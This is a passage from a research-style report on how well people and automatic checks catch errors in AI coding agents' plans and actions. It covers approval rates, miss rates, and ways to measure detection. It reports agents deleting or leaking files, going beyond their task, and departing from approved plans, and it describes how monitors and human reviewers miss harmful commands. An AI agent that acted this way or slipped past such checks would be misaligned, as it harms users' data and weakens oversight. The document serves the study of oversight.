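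Public complaints about coding agents also suggest that checking a plan can catch only some errors. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 reports of agents that destroyed or leaked files, or had a weakness that could let them do so. The errors most likely to show up in a plan are pursuing the wrong goal and going beyond the task. The published counts for these errors overlap, so they give only a range of 103 to 126 reports (36% to 43%) in which one or both occurred. Other errors would not have been visible in a plan. For example, one agent wiped an entire drive because it misplaced the quotation marks in a command, a detail that no ordinary plan would include.

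A reviewer also needs some reason to think that a step is wrong. In 68 of the 95 failed runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In only 32 of these, the evidence was already there when the error entered. In the other 36, it appeared as the work went on, so a person reading the plan beforehand would have had to rely on their own knowledge, whereas someone at a later checkpoint could have used what the agent had found.

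### What better plans achieve

Tracing a failure to the plan doesn't prove that a better plan would have succeeded. Sun and colleagues tested whether improving the plan helps, using 200 tasks for conversational agents. Three models each wrote a plan and revised it after criticism from Gemini 3 Pro, and the researchers then ran both versions.

| Model | Correct plans, before and after revision | Average reward, before and after revision |
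|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.0%, 65.5% | 0.56, 0.63 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 32.5%, 62.5% | 0.58, 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.0%, 83.5% | 0.62, 0.69 |

If a full success earns a reward of 1, each additional success took between four and ten additional correct plans. Many of the flawed plans must have worked anyway, or failed for other reasons once corrected. An AI critic reviewed the plans, so the result shows how much correcting plans helps, not how well people do it.

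Poor execution can also undo the benefit of a good plan. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) gave agents plans based on expert notes for 104 tasks on live websites. GPT-5 nano completed 36.4% of the tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 29.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 17.3%. About a third of GPT-5 nano's actions changed nothing on the page. These are small models from 2025, and stronger ones would follow the same plans better. As execution improves, a larger share of the remaining failures will come from plans, so the maximum share that plan review can prevent should rise.

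### Departures from stated plans

An agent may depart from its plan even when a person has read that plan carefully. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared stated plans with logged actions in 2,646 real coding sessions. On average, agents abandoned 27.7% of their stated steps.

That figure is rough. The researchers sorted steps and actions into six broad types, such as reading, writing and running commands, so an agent that edited the wrong file would still count as following a plan to edit one. An agent could also be counted as departing from a step it never stated, because the language model that extracted the steps sometimes produced ones that the agent had not stated. The researchers found 33 of these among 171 extracted steps they checked by hand. Most of the steps also came from the agents' running commentary rather than from formal task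 lists, so the 27.7% is not the rate at which agents break plans that users have approved.

Departing from a plan is not necessarily a mistake, since an agent may learn something that gives it a good reason to do so. Developers were no more likely to change an agent's code later when the agent had strayed further from its plan (odds ratio 1.00, 95% confidence interval 0.74 to 1.35). In the database move, adding a backup would be welcome, but skipping the comparison of order counts would be dangerous.

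Plans are also much less detailed than the work. The median session had six stated steps and 59 actions, or about ten actions per step. The agents' closing summaries mentioned only about one action in eleven, so the log of actions is a better place to check whether an agent kept to the plan.

### How often AI plans contain errors

The tests by Sun and colleagues give the best figures for whole plans by strong models. The last row comes from separate tasks that the researchers made impossible by removing information the agent needed.

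| Result | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan not fully correct | 25.5% | 28.7% | 35.9% |
| Plan left out a required part of the task | 2.9% | 6.5% | 4.5% |
| Plan relied on invented facts | 3.8% | 2.7% | 5.3% |
| Model did not decline when information was missing | 60% | 57% | 81% |

The low figures for omissions are encouraging, since missing steps are hard to notice. But these figures cover only parts of the task that the plan had to include. A missing prerequisite, such as the backup in the database move, would probably count as a logic error instead. The last row is more worrying, because a model that lacks information about which server to copy from may still produce a plan that looks complete.

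Fewer studies report error rates per step. In the web study by Aghzal and colleagues, GPT-5 nano's plans in ordinary language averaged 5.5 steps, compared with three in the human plans. The model's plans left out 4.2% of the human steps and only partly covered another 5.7%. Counting both as errors, that is about 0.3 per plan, or five per 100 of the model's steps. Rahman and colleagues found similar rates for agents' actions, 3.0% and 5.3%.

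Another 29.4% of GPT-5 nano's steps matched nothing in the human plan. Some were sensible precautions, such as a second search in case the first failed. These extra steps aren't all errors, but they do give the reviewer more to read.

About three in ten plans from 2025 models contain an error, and a reasonable estimate is three to five errors per 100 steps. Current models probably make fewer errors on the same tasks, but users also give them longer and harder tasks.

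### Designs of approval prompts

Products differ in how much they ask a person to decide at once.

| Design | What the person decides | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | Whether one command or file change may go ahead | A single task can produce dozens of requests |
| Standing permission | Whether the agent may stop asking about one kind of action | Permissions build up, and people seldom withdraw them |
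| Boundary | Which folders, websites or tools the agent may use | Mistakes inside the boundary still go through |
| Approving a whole plan | Whether the listed steps are right | Each step can cover many actions, and the agent may depart from the plan |
| AI check | What to do when the check keeps blocking the agent | The check misses some harmful actions |
| Approving results | Whether to keep changes that the agent has made provisionally | Some effects, such as a leaked password, cannot be undone |

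Most products combine several of these controls. Wang and colleagues found boundaries in 16 of 21 production systems, approval of single actions in 15 and written rules in 14. Zhong and colleagues found that, by default, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and VS Code Copilot asked for approval before using their built-in tools to change a file in the project folder, while Codex, OpenCode and Cursor did not. Approval rates from different products therefore cover different mixes of requests.

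An agent's approval rules can change quickly, as Claude Code's did. When Anthropic introduced automatic checking, its *Auto mode for Claude Code* described a default in which the user had to approve every file change and shell command. In August 2026 Anthropic made the automatic check the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. If the check blocks the agent three times in a row or 20 times in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user.

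In Anthropic's tests, described in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the check let through 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted and blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary ones. When it missed a harmful action, it had usually detected the danger but misclassified the action as approved by the user. Anthropic advises against using the check in place of careful human review for critical systems.

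When users approve results, they decide after the agent has done the work but before its changes become permanent. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, the agent noticed the damage and undid it. In the other three, the harmful changes were still on hold, and the user would have had to spot them before accepting. This system would help with files on the shop owner's computer, but it would not restore a database deleted from a remote server.

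### What people approve

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests for permission to take single actions but reject 39% of plans. An earlier approval rate for permission requests was 93%.

The gap probably has several causes. Users see a plan once, before the work begins, and have to consider what they actually want, whereas permission requests interrupt work already under way and are mostly routine. Developers also seem to care more about planning. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents. Only 34% gave their agents a high degree of independence in planning, the lowest share for any of 11 activities, compared with 53% for testing.

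Many people turn off some or all permission requests. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions start with the requests switched off, and that 62% of users have either used that setting or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a request.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

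In the same survey, 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% at requests they had not expected. Focusing on risky requests is a sensible use of limited attention, but it works only if people can tell from the request that it is risky.

Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't necessarily review its actions carefully. Wu and colleagues found that 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code still often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who didn't (70% against 43%). This association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people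 had used agents, which might otherwise have explained it.

Zhong and colleagues found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 file-damage reports. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent proceed without asking. In 31, the agent asked but its request was uninformative. Six reports involved both problems. A request to run a short setup script, for example, doesn't show what the script contains. Clearer prompts might have helped in the 31 cases, but not when the user had switched the prompts off.

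These counts don't show how dangerous automatic approval is, because they leave out the sessions in which nothing went wrong.

### Why a high approval rate is not a miss rate

Users can be right to approve nearly every permission request if few requests are harmful. If 1% were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests. Users who reject 3% could then be catching every harmful request, with some false alarms, or they could be rejecting requests at random and catching only about 3% of the harmful ones. If 10% of requests were harmful, users who reject 3% would catch at most 30% of the harmful ones. Unless more than 3% of requests are harmful, the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users miss any.

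The figure for plans is just as ambiguous. The rejection rate is *pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*, where *p* is the share of plans that are flawed, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false alarm rate. Suppose that 30% of plans are flawed, as the tests of 2025 models suggest, and that users reject a plan only because they believe it contains an error. Each of these combinations would then produce a rejection rate of 39%:

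| Sound plans rejected | Flawed plans rejected |
|---|---|
| 13% | 100% |
| 25% | 72% |
| 39% | 39% |
| 50% | 13% |

Users who reject 39% of plans could be excellent reviewers or no better than chance. They may also reject a sound plan because they have changed their minds or prefer another approach.

Anthropic measured how often people fail to refuse a single dangerous command. It hired 1,053 testers for what they believed was an ordinary coding study, and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in the session, and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests. The automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

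Anthropic's testers missed 86% of clearly dangerous commands. Yan's participants did much better, blocking 60% of unrequested actions when they decided on each one, but they had fewer routine requests to read, and the requests were in plain language. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many routine ones while trying to finish a coding task, and they worked in a test environment where a mistake could not damage their own projects. Anthropic was also making the case for its automatic check, and the published figures don't include how many safe commands the testers refused. Even so, such a high miss rate is strong evidence that many people approve commands without reading them.

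The same experiment shows that a person may add little to an AI check. The check missed 116 of the commands, and the testers caught only six of those (5%), although they caught 13.6% of all the commands. If the testers and the check had failed independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116. Both probably missed some commands because those commands looked harmless.

These records don't give the detection rate for plans, but a firm could estimate it by auditing random samples of approved and rejected plans, using specialists who don't know what the user decided. Suppose users reject 390 of 1,000 plans, and the audit finds errors in 60% of the rejected plans and 10% of the approved ones. Users would have rejected 234 flawed plans and approved 61, for a detection rate of 79%. They would also have rejected 156 of 705 sound plans, a false alarm rate of 22%. Auditing 400 approved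 plans would estimate the 10% figure to within about three percentage points.

The firm would also need to record why users rejected each plan and which errors they pointed out, because users may reject a plan after changing their minds or without noticing its worst fault. Recording the plan's length, the time spent reading it and the number of reviewers would show how each relates to error detection. The firm would need to audit plans even when it knows how they turned out, because flawed plans often succeed and a sound one can fail, as the trip to Japan showed.

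## Estimates by plan length and number of reviewers

A firm can measure how many errors its reviewers miss by auditing its own plans. Without an audit, it can still use a simple model to combine figures from other work and estimate what they would mean for plans of different lengths.

Suppose each step of a plan has the same chance *e* of containing an error, with a missing step counted as an error at the place where it belongs. The reviewer misses each error with probability *m*. After the review, a given step then has a chance *em* of containing an error, and a plan of *N* steps has a chance 1 − (1 − *em*)ᴺ of containing at least one. This assumes that somebody fixes every error the reviewer finds without adding a new one, and that the reviewer then approves the plan.

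Both *e* and *m* are assumptions, and readers with better figures can use those instead. The examples use an error rate of 2% per step, a little below the estimate of three to five errors per 100 steps for 2025 models, because newer models probably make fewer errors.

The miss rates come from several kinds of work, some already discussed. *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) cites a literature review in which software inspections found 57% of defects on average.

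| Review | Errors missed | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 18% | 64% | 87% |
| One person, everyday-task experiment | 87% | 16% | 59% | 83% |
| Average software inspection | 43% | 8% | 35% | 58% |
| One nurse | 34% | 7% | 29% | 49% |
| Two nurses | 22% | 4% | 20% | 36% |
| One person, THERP value, tripled for long plans | 10% or 30% | 2% | 26% | 45% |
| One person, THERP value | 10% | 2% | 9.5% | 18% |
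| Two people, high dependence | 5.5% | 1.1% | 5.4% | 10% |
| Two people, moderate dependence | 2.3% | 0.5% | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| Two people, zero dependence | 1% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 2.0% |

The last three columns give the share of approved plans that still contain an error. With a constant miss rate of 10%, this share rises from 2% to 18% only because longer plans contain more errors. The tripled row uses THERP's ratio for skipped steps, which describes people carrying out a procedure. The row shows how much a length effect of that size would matter, but does not estimate the actual effect.

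The lowest figures are all based on THERP's estimates for reactor staff. The nurses' miss rates were measured, and they give much worse results. Only the 87% figure comes from people judging AI plans, and the flaws in those plans were unusually hard to see.

A second reviewer helps in every version of the model. Even at high dependence, the share of 50-step plans with a surviving error falls from 9.5% to 5.4%. Reviewers beyond the second may add little. El-Emam and Laitenberger describe an experiment by Adam Porter and others in which two code inspectors found significantly more defects than one did, but four found about as many as two.

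### Which input matters most

The average number of surviving errors per plan is *N* × *e* × *m*, where *N* is the number of steps, *e* is the error rate per step and *m* is the share of errors that reviewers miss. Halving any one of the three has the same effect, but some could plausibly vary more than others. The table below starts from a 50-step plan with errors in 2% of steps and a 34% miss rate, which leaves at least one error in 29% of approved plans. It then changes one input at a time, over a range chosen by judgement.

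| Input | Range | Approved plans with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 10% to 87% | 9.5% to 59% |
| Number of steps | 10 to 100 | 7% to 49% |
| Errors per 100 steps | 1 to 5 | 16% to 58% |
| Dependence of an added second reviewer | Zero to complete | 11% to 29% |

The miss rate has the widest range and is the input firms know least about. Firms can count the steps in a plan, and specialists can estimate the agent's error rate by auditing a sample.

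In this model, splitting a 50-step plan into five ten-step plans makes no difference, because the job still has 50 steps. Splitting helps only if people miss a smaller share of errors in short plans.

### Errors that come in clusters

The model also gives every step the same chance of being wrong, whatever came before it. Rahman and colleagues found that an agent's next step was 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong after a wrong step as after a correct one. If steps in a written plan followed this pattern, with a factor of 12 and the same 2% average error rate, 56% of unreviewed 50-step plans would contain an error instead of 64%, because the errors would be concentrated in fewer plans. With a reviewer who misses 10% of errors, the share would fall only from 9.5% to 9.3%, because an error that survives the review is usually the only one left in its plan, even if it started in a cluster.

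It is harder to tell whether errors become more common towards the end of a job. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposes a constant risk of failure per unit of task length. An agent that completes tasks of a given length half the time would then complete tasks about a third as long 80% of the time. Later analyses concluded that the risk falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that a curve of success against task length can't establish this. Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and the long tasks that agents complete are mostly easy ones, so the average risk can seem to fall even if it is constant within each task.

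Zhao used repeated runs of the same tasks to separate the two explanations. In an older dataset, the results for five frontier models suggest that the risk rises as a task goes on, but only under assumptions that can't be checked with the data. In a newer dataset, the result depends on how the researchers obtained the human completion times. If the risk does rise during a task, and also rises over the course of a written plan, the estimates for 100 steps are too low.

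### When reading time is fixed

The earlier search-theory formula can replace the constant miss rate when a reader spends the same *T* minutes on every plan. The detection rate for an *N*-step plan is then 1 − exp(−*cT*/*N*), where *c* reflects how quickly the reader finds errors. If the reader finds 70% of errors at 25 seconds per step, as in the earlier figure, *c* is about 2.9 per minute.

| Steps | Errors found in 5 minutes | Approved plans with an error | Reading time at 30 seconds per step | Approved plans with an error |
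|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 76% | 5% | 5 minutes | 5% |
| 50 | 25% | 53% | 25 minutes | 21% |
| 100 | 13% | 83% | 50 minutes | 38% |

Without review, 87% of 100-step plans would contain an error, and a five-minute review barely lowers that figure. Reading at a steady pace works much better, but it takes 50 minutes, and few people will spend that long on a plan.

Kee (2017), in *Survey of Visual Search Performance Models to Evaluate Accuracy and Speed*, explains that the formula describes random search, in which the eye may return to places it has already covered, rather than systematic search, in which it never does. Real searchers seem to fall in between, since they try to be systematic but forget where they have looked. Most people read a plan from top to bottom, so the formula may underestimate how well they search when they have time to finish. Kee also reports that people found second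 and third targets faster than the random-search model predicted.

In another respect, the formula is too optimistic, because it implies that a reader with enough time will find every error. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) uses a version in which the miss rate falls towards a floor instead of zero. For example, an owner who has never heard of a backup won't notice that the database move lacks one, however long they read. If a reader can never spot 20% of errors, 18% of 50-step plans will still contain an error after unlimited reading.

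Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, uses the same search formula to work out how long checking is worthwhile. Suppose that an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to repair before the run and 600 minutes to put right afterwards. Checking then pays whenever more than about 0.85% of plans are flawed. The best reading time is about 18 minutes per plan if 30% are flawed, and about six if 3% are. In both cases, 0.85% of plans go ahead with an error, because the ideal reader responds to a better agent by reading less. (Lijo's model allows at most one important error per plan, so it suits short plans better than long ones.)

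Trusting a plan too much loses more time than trusting it too little. In the same example, with 30% of plans flawed, a reader who believes errors are ten times rarer than they are loses 33.5 minutes per plan, counting later damage, compared with seven minutes for a reader who believes they are ten times more common than they are. Lijo tested misplaced trust in an AI reviewer that checked drafts containing nine figures each. When told that the drafting model erred ten times less often than it did, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per draft than when given the true rate. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of drafts, compared with none when given the true rate. People may react less strongly to being told a wrong error rate.

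Many reviewers can't choose how long they read. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) expresses the limit as *V* × *L* ≤ *C*, where *V* is the number of items, *L* the time a proper review takes and *C* the time available. A reviewer who receives 40 plans of 50 steps a day would need almost 17 hours to read them at 30 seconds per step. With only four hours a day, or six minutes per plan, the reviewer would find 29% of the errors instead of 76%. *Flow-by-Flow* cites evidence of the same problem in patent offices. After promotions that cut the hours allowed per application, examiners searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

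Checking less under pressure can be rational. In Bartolucci and Vivo's queueing model, every minute spent on one draft delays all the others, so a reviewer with a long queue does best by letting more drafts through unread and spending less time on the rest.

Firms can also choose which plans people read. How much review an agent needs depends on more than its average error rate. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a test of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

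### The cost of false alarms

The model so far leaves out wrong objections. If a reviewer objects to each sound step with probability *f*, they will raise *N*(1 − *e*)*f* needless objections per plan on average. In Yan's experiment, people who decided on every action refused 6% of the necessary ones. At that rate, a reviewer would raise about three needless objections to a 50-step plan, which contains only one real error on average. If each takes five minutes to settle, they would add about 15 minutes to the review.

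Needless objections do more damage when they lead to bad edits. If a share *b* of them put a new error into the plan, review removes *e*(1 − *m*) errors per step and adds (1 − *e*)*fb*. If 2% of steps contain errors, and reviewers miss 34% of these and object to 6% of correct steps, review improves the plan on average as long as *b* is below 22%. If a better agent made errors in 0.2% of steps, *b* would have to be below 2.2%. False alarms therefore matter more as agents improve, unless reviewers also become less likely to object.

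When the error rate is 2%, the limit is about 2% for a reviewer who objects to sound and flawed steps equally often. This is a problem for the second row of the first table, because participants in the experiment by He and colleagues distrusted sound plans as often as flawed ones. The drop from 64% to 59% is calculated on the assumption that every justified objection leads to a repair and no unjustified one does harm.

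*Argus* (2026), which describes a system of AI agents with a reviewing role, gives a formula that applies when reviewers reject plans without repairing them. If a share *p* of plans is sound, and the reviewer accepts sound plans with probability *α* and flawed ones with probability *β*, the share of accepted plans that are sound is *αp*/(*αp* + *β*(1 − *p*)). In the everyday-task experiment, *α* and *β* were equal, so they cancel out, and 64% of accepted 50-step plans would contain an error, the same as with no review.

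### Measuring detection with seeded errors

An organisation can replace the assumed miss rate with its own by planting errors in plans and counting how many its reviewers miss. Asking reviewers how well they do is less reliable. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent were confident while missing silent defects, because they ran generic checks. However, El-Emam and Laitenberger cite a study in which professional inspectors judged their own effectiveness accurately.

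The number of seeded errors needed depends on the precision wanted. Estimating a detection rate *d* to within ±*w* with 95% confidence takes about 1.96² × *d*(1 − *d*)/*w*² errors. For a margin of five percentage points, that is 138 errors if the rate is near 90% and about 345 if it is near the nurses' 66%, because measured rates vary more by chance when the true rate is closer to 50%.

These numbers hold only if each error is found or missed independently of the others. If each plan contained five seeded errors and the results within a plan had a correlation of 0.2, an organisation would need about 250 errors instead of 138. It would also need a separate sample for each kind of error it wanted to assess, since the average can be good even if nobody notices missing steps. To compare short and long plans, the test would need about 290 errors in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall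 from 80% to 70% in the share of errors found.

A perfect score on a small test does not rule out a substantial miss rate. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives surgeons a simple rule for estimating the risk of a complication they have not yet seen. If something has not happened in *n* cases, the upper 95% limit on its probability is about 3/*n*. A team that catches all 60 seeded errors could therefore still have a miss rate as high as 5%. The same rule can help a firm decide when to stop checking. In Lijo's example, where checking is worthwhile above an error rate of 0.85%, a firm would need 352 audited drafts without an error before it could safely stop.

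*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) provides a useful design, although it tested AI models on scientific papers. The researchers prepared a clean copy of each paper to measure false alarms and three copies with four planted errors each. A single copy with all 12 errors would have been less like a real paper. Each type of error appeared once in subtle, once in clear and once in blatant form. A firm could do the same with plans, but it would have to give each version to different people, because anyone who checked more than one would remember the errors.

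Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than real ones. Litvak notes that nobody knows how the errors planted in the psychology papers compare with those such papers normally contain. Errors that specialists found in the firm's past plans are probably the best source of errors to plant. Software must also remove every planted error before the plan runs, whatever the reviewer decides.

Seeding also changes how often reviewers meet an error. If 5% of plans are flawed and a firm plants an error in one plan in ten, the share with an error rises to 14.5%. If it plants errors in half of them, the share rises to 52.5%. Reviewers may then become far more alert, and if the effect were as large as in Jeremy Wolfe's search experiments, the test could make the miss rate look about a quarter of its true value.

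Seeding fewer plans avoids most of this distortion but takes longer. With one seeded error in every 50 plans, it takes 6,900 plans to include 138 errors. A department that reviews 200 plans a day would finish in about five weeks, while a shop owner who reviews ten a day would need almost two years. A large firm could also seed errors permanently to keep its reviewers alert, but the measured rate would then hold only while the seeding continued.

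### Estimating the errors that two reviewers missed

Capture-recapture needs no planted errors. Ecologists use it to estimate how many animals there are by marking those they catch and counting the marked ones in a second catch. Software inspectors have used it since 1992, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004).

Suppose two people read a long plan separately and list the errors they find before talking to each other. The first finds eight errors, the second finds six, and four are on both lists. The second reader found half of the first reader's errors. If the second reader also found half of all the errors, the plan contains 12 (8 × 6 / 4). Together the readers found ten different errors, so about two remain.

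The method fails if the lists share no errors, because the formula then divides by zero. A correction by Douglas Chapman avoids this by using (9 × 7)/5 − 1, which gives 11.6 for the same lists. Thelin, Petersson and Runeson (2002), in *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections*, argue for reporting a range as well as a single estimate. With numbers this small, the usual approximation gives a total of 10 to 15 errors, so between zero and five could remain unfound.

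A worse problem is that both readers tend to find the same easy errors. If the plan also lacked five steps that neither reader would think of, their lists and the estimate of 12 would stay the same, but the true total would be 17. The large overlap makes the review look thorough, although it only reflects the readers' shared strengths.

El-Emam and Laitenberger measured this bias by simulating 1,000 inspections of a document with 30 defects under each of 48 sets of conditions. In two of these sets, each inspector had a 72% chance of finding an easy defect and an 8% chance of finding a hard one. When a third of the defects were hard, Chapman's formula typically underestimated the total by 27%. When two-thirds were hard, it typically underestimated the total by 53%, giving about 14 defects instead of 30.

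Giving reviewers different roles has the opposite effect and makes the estimate too high. If one person checks details against the request and the other looks for missing steps, their lists will hardly overlap. If they find eight and six errors, with only one in common, the simple formula estimates 48 errors in total. Separate roles may help reviewers find errors, but they make this estimate useless.

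Researchers disagree about whether two readers are enough for capture-recapture estimates. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* concludes that no version of the method is accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and that the underestimates are substantial. El-Emam and Laitenberger think Chapman's formula is good enough for deciding whether to inspect a document again, which doesn't require an exact count, but they found that its decision accuracy was often below 70%.

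In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam propose correcting the estimate with a factor based on past experience. A firm could obtain that factor by having specialists audit some of the plans that two people have read. Until then, it can treat a high estimate from two people with the same instructions as a reason to read the plan again, but a low estimate is poor evidence that the plan is safe.
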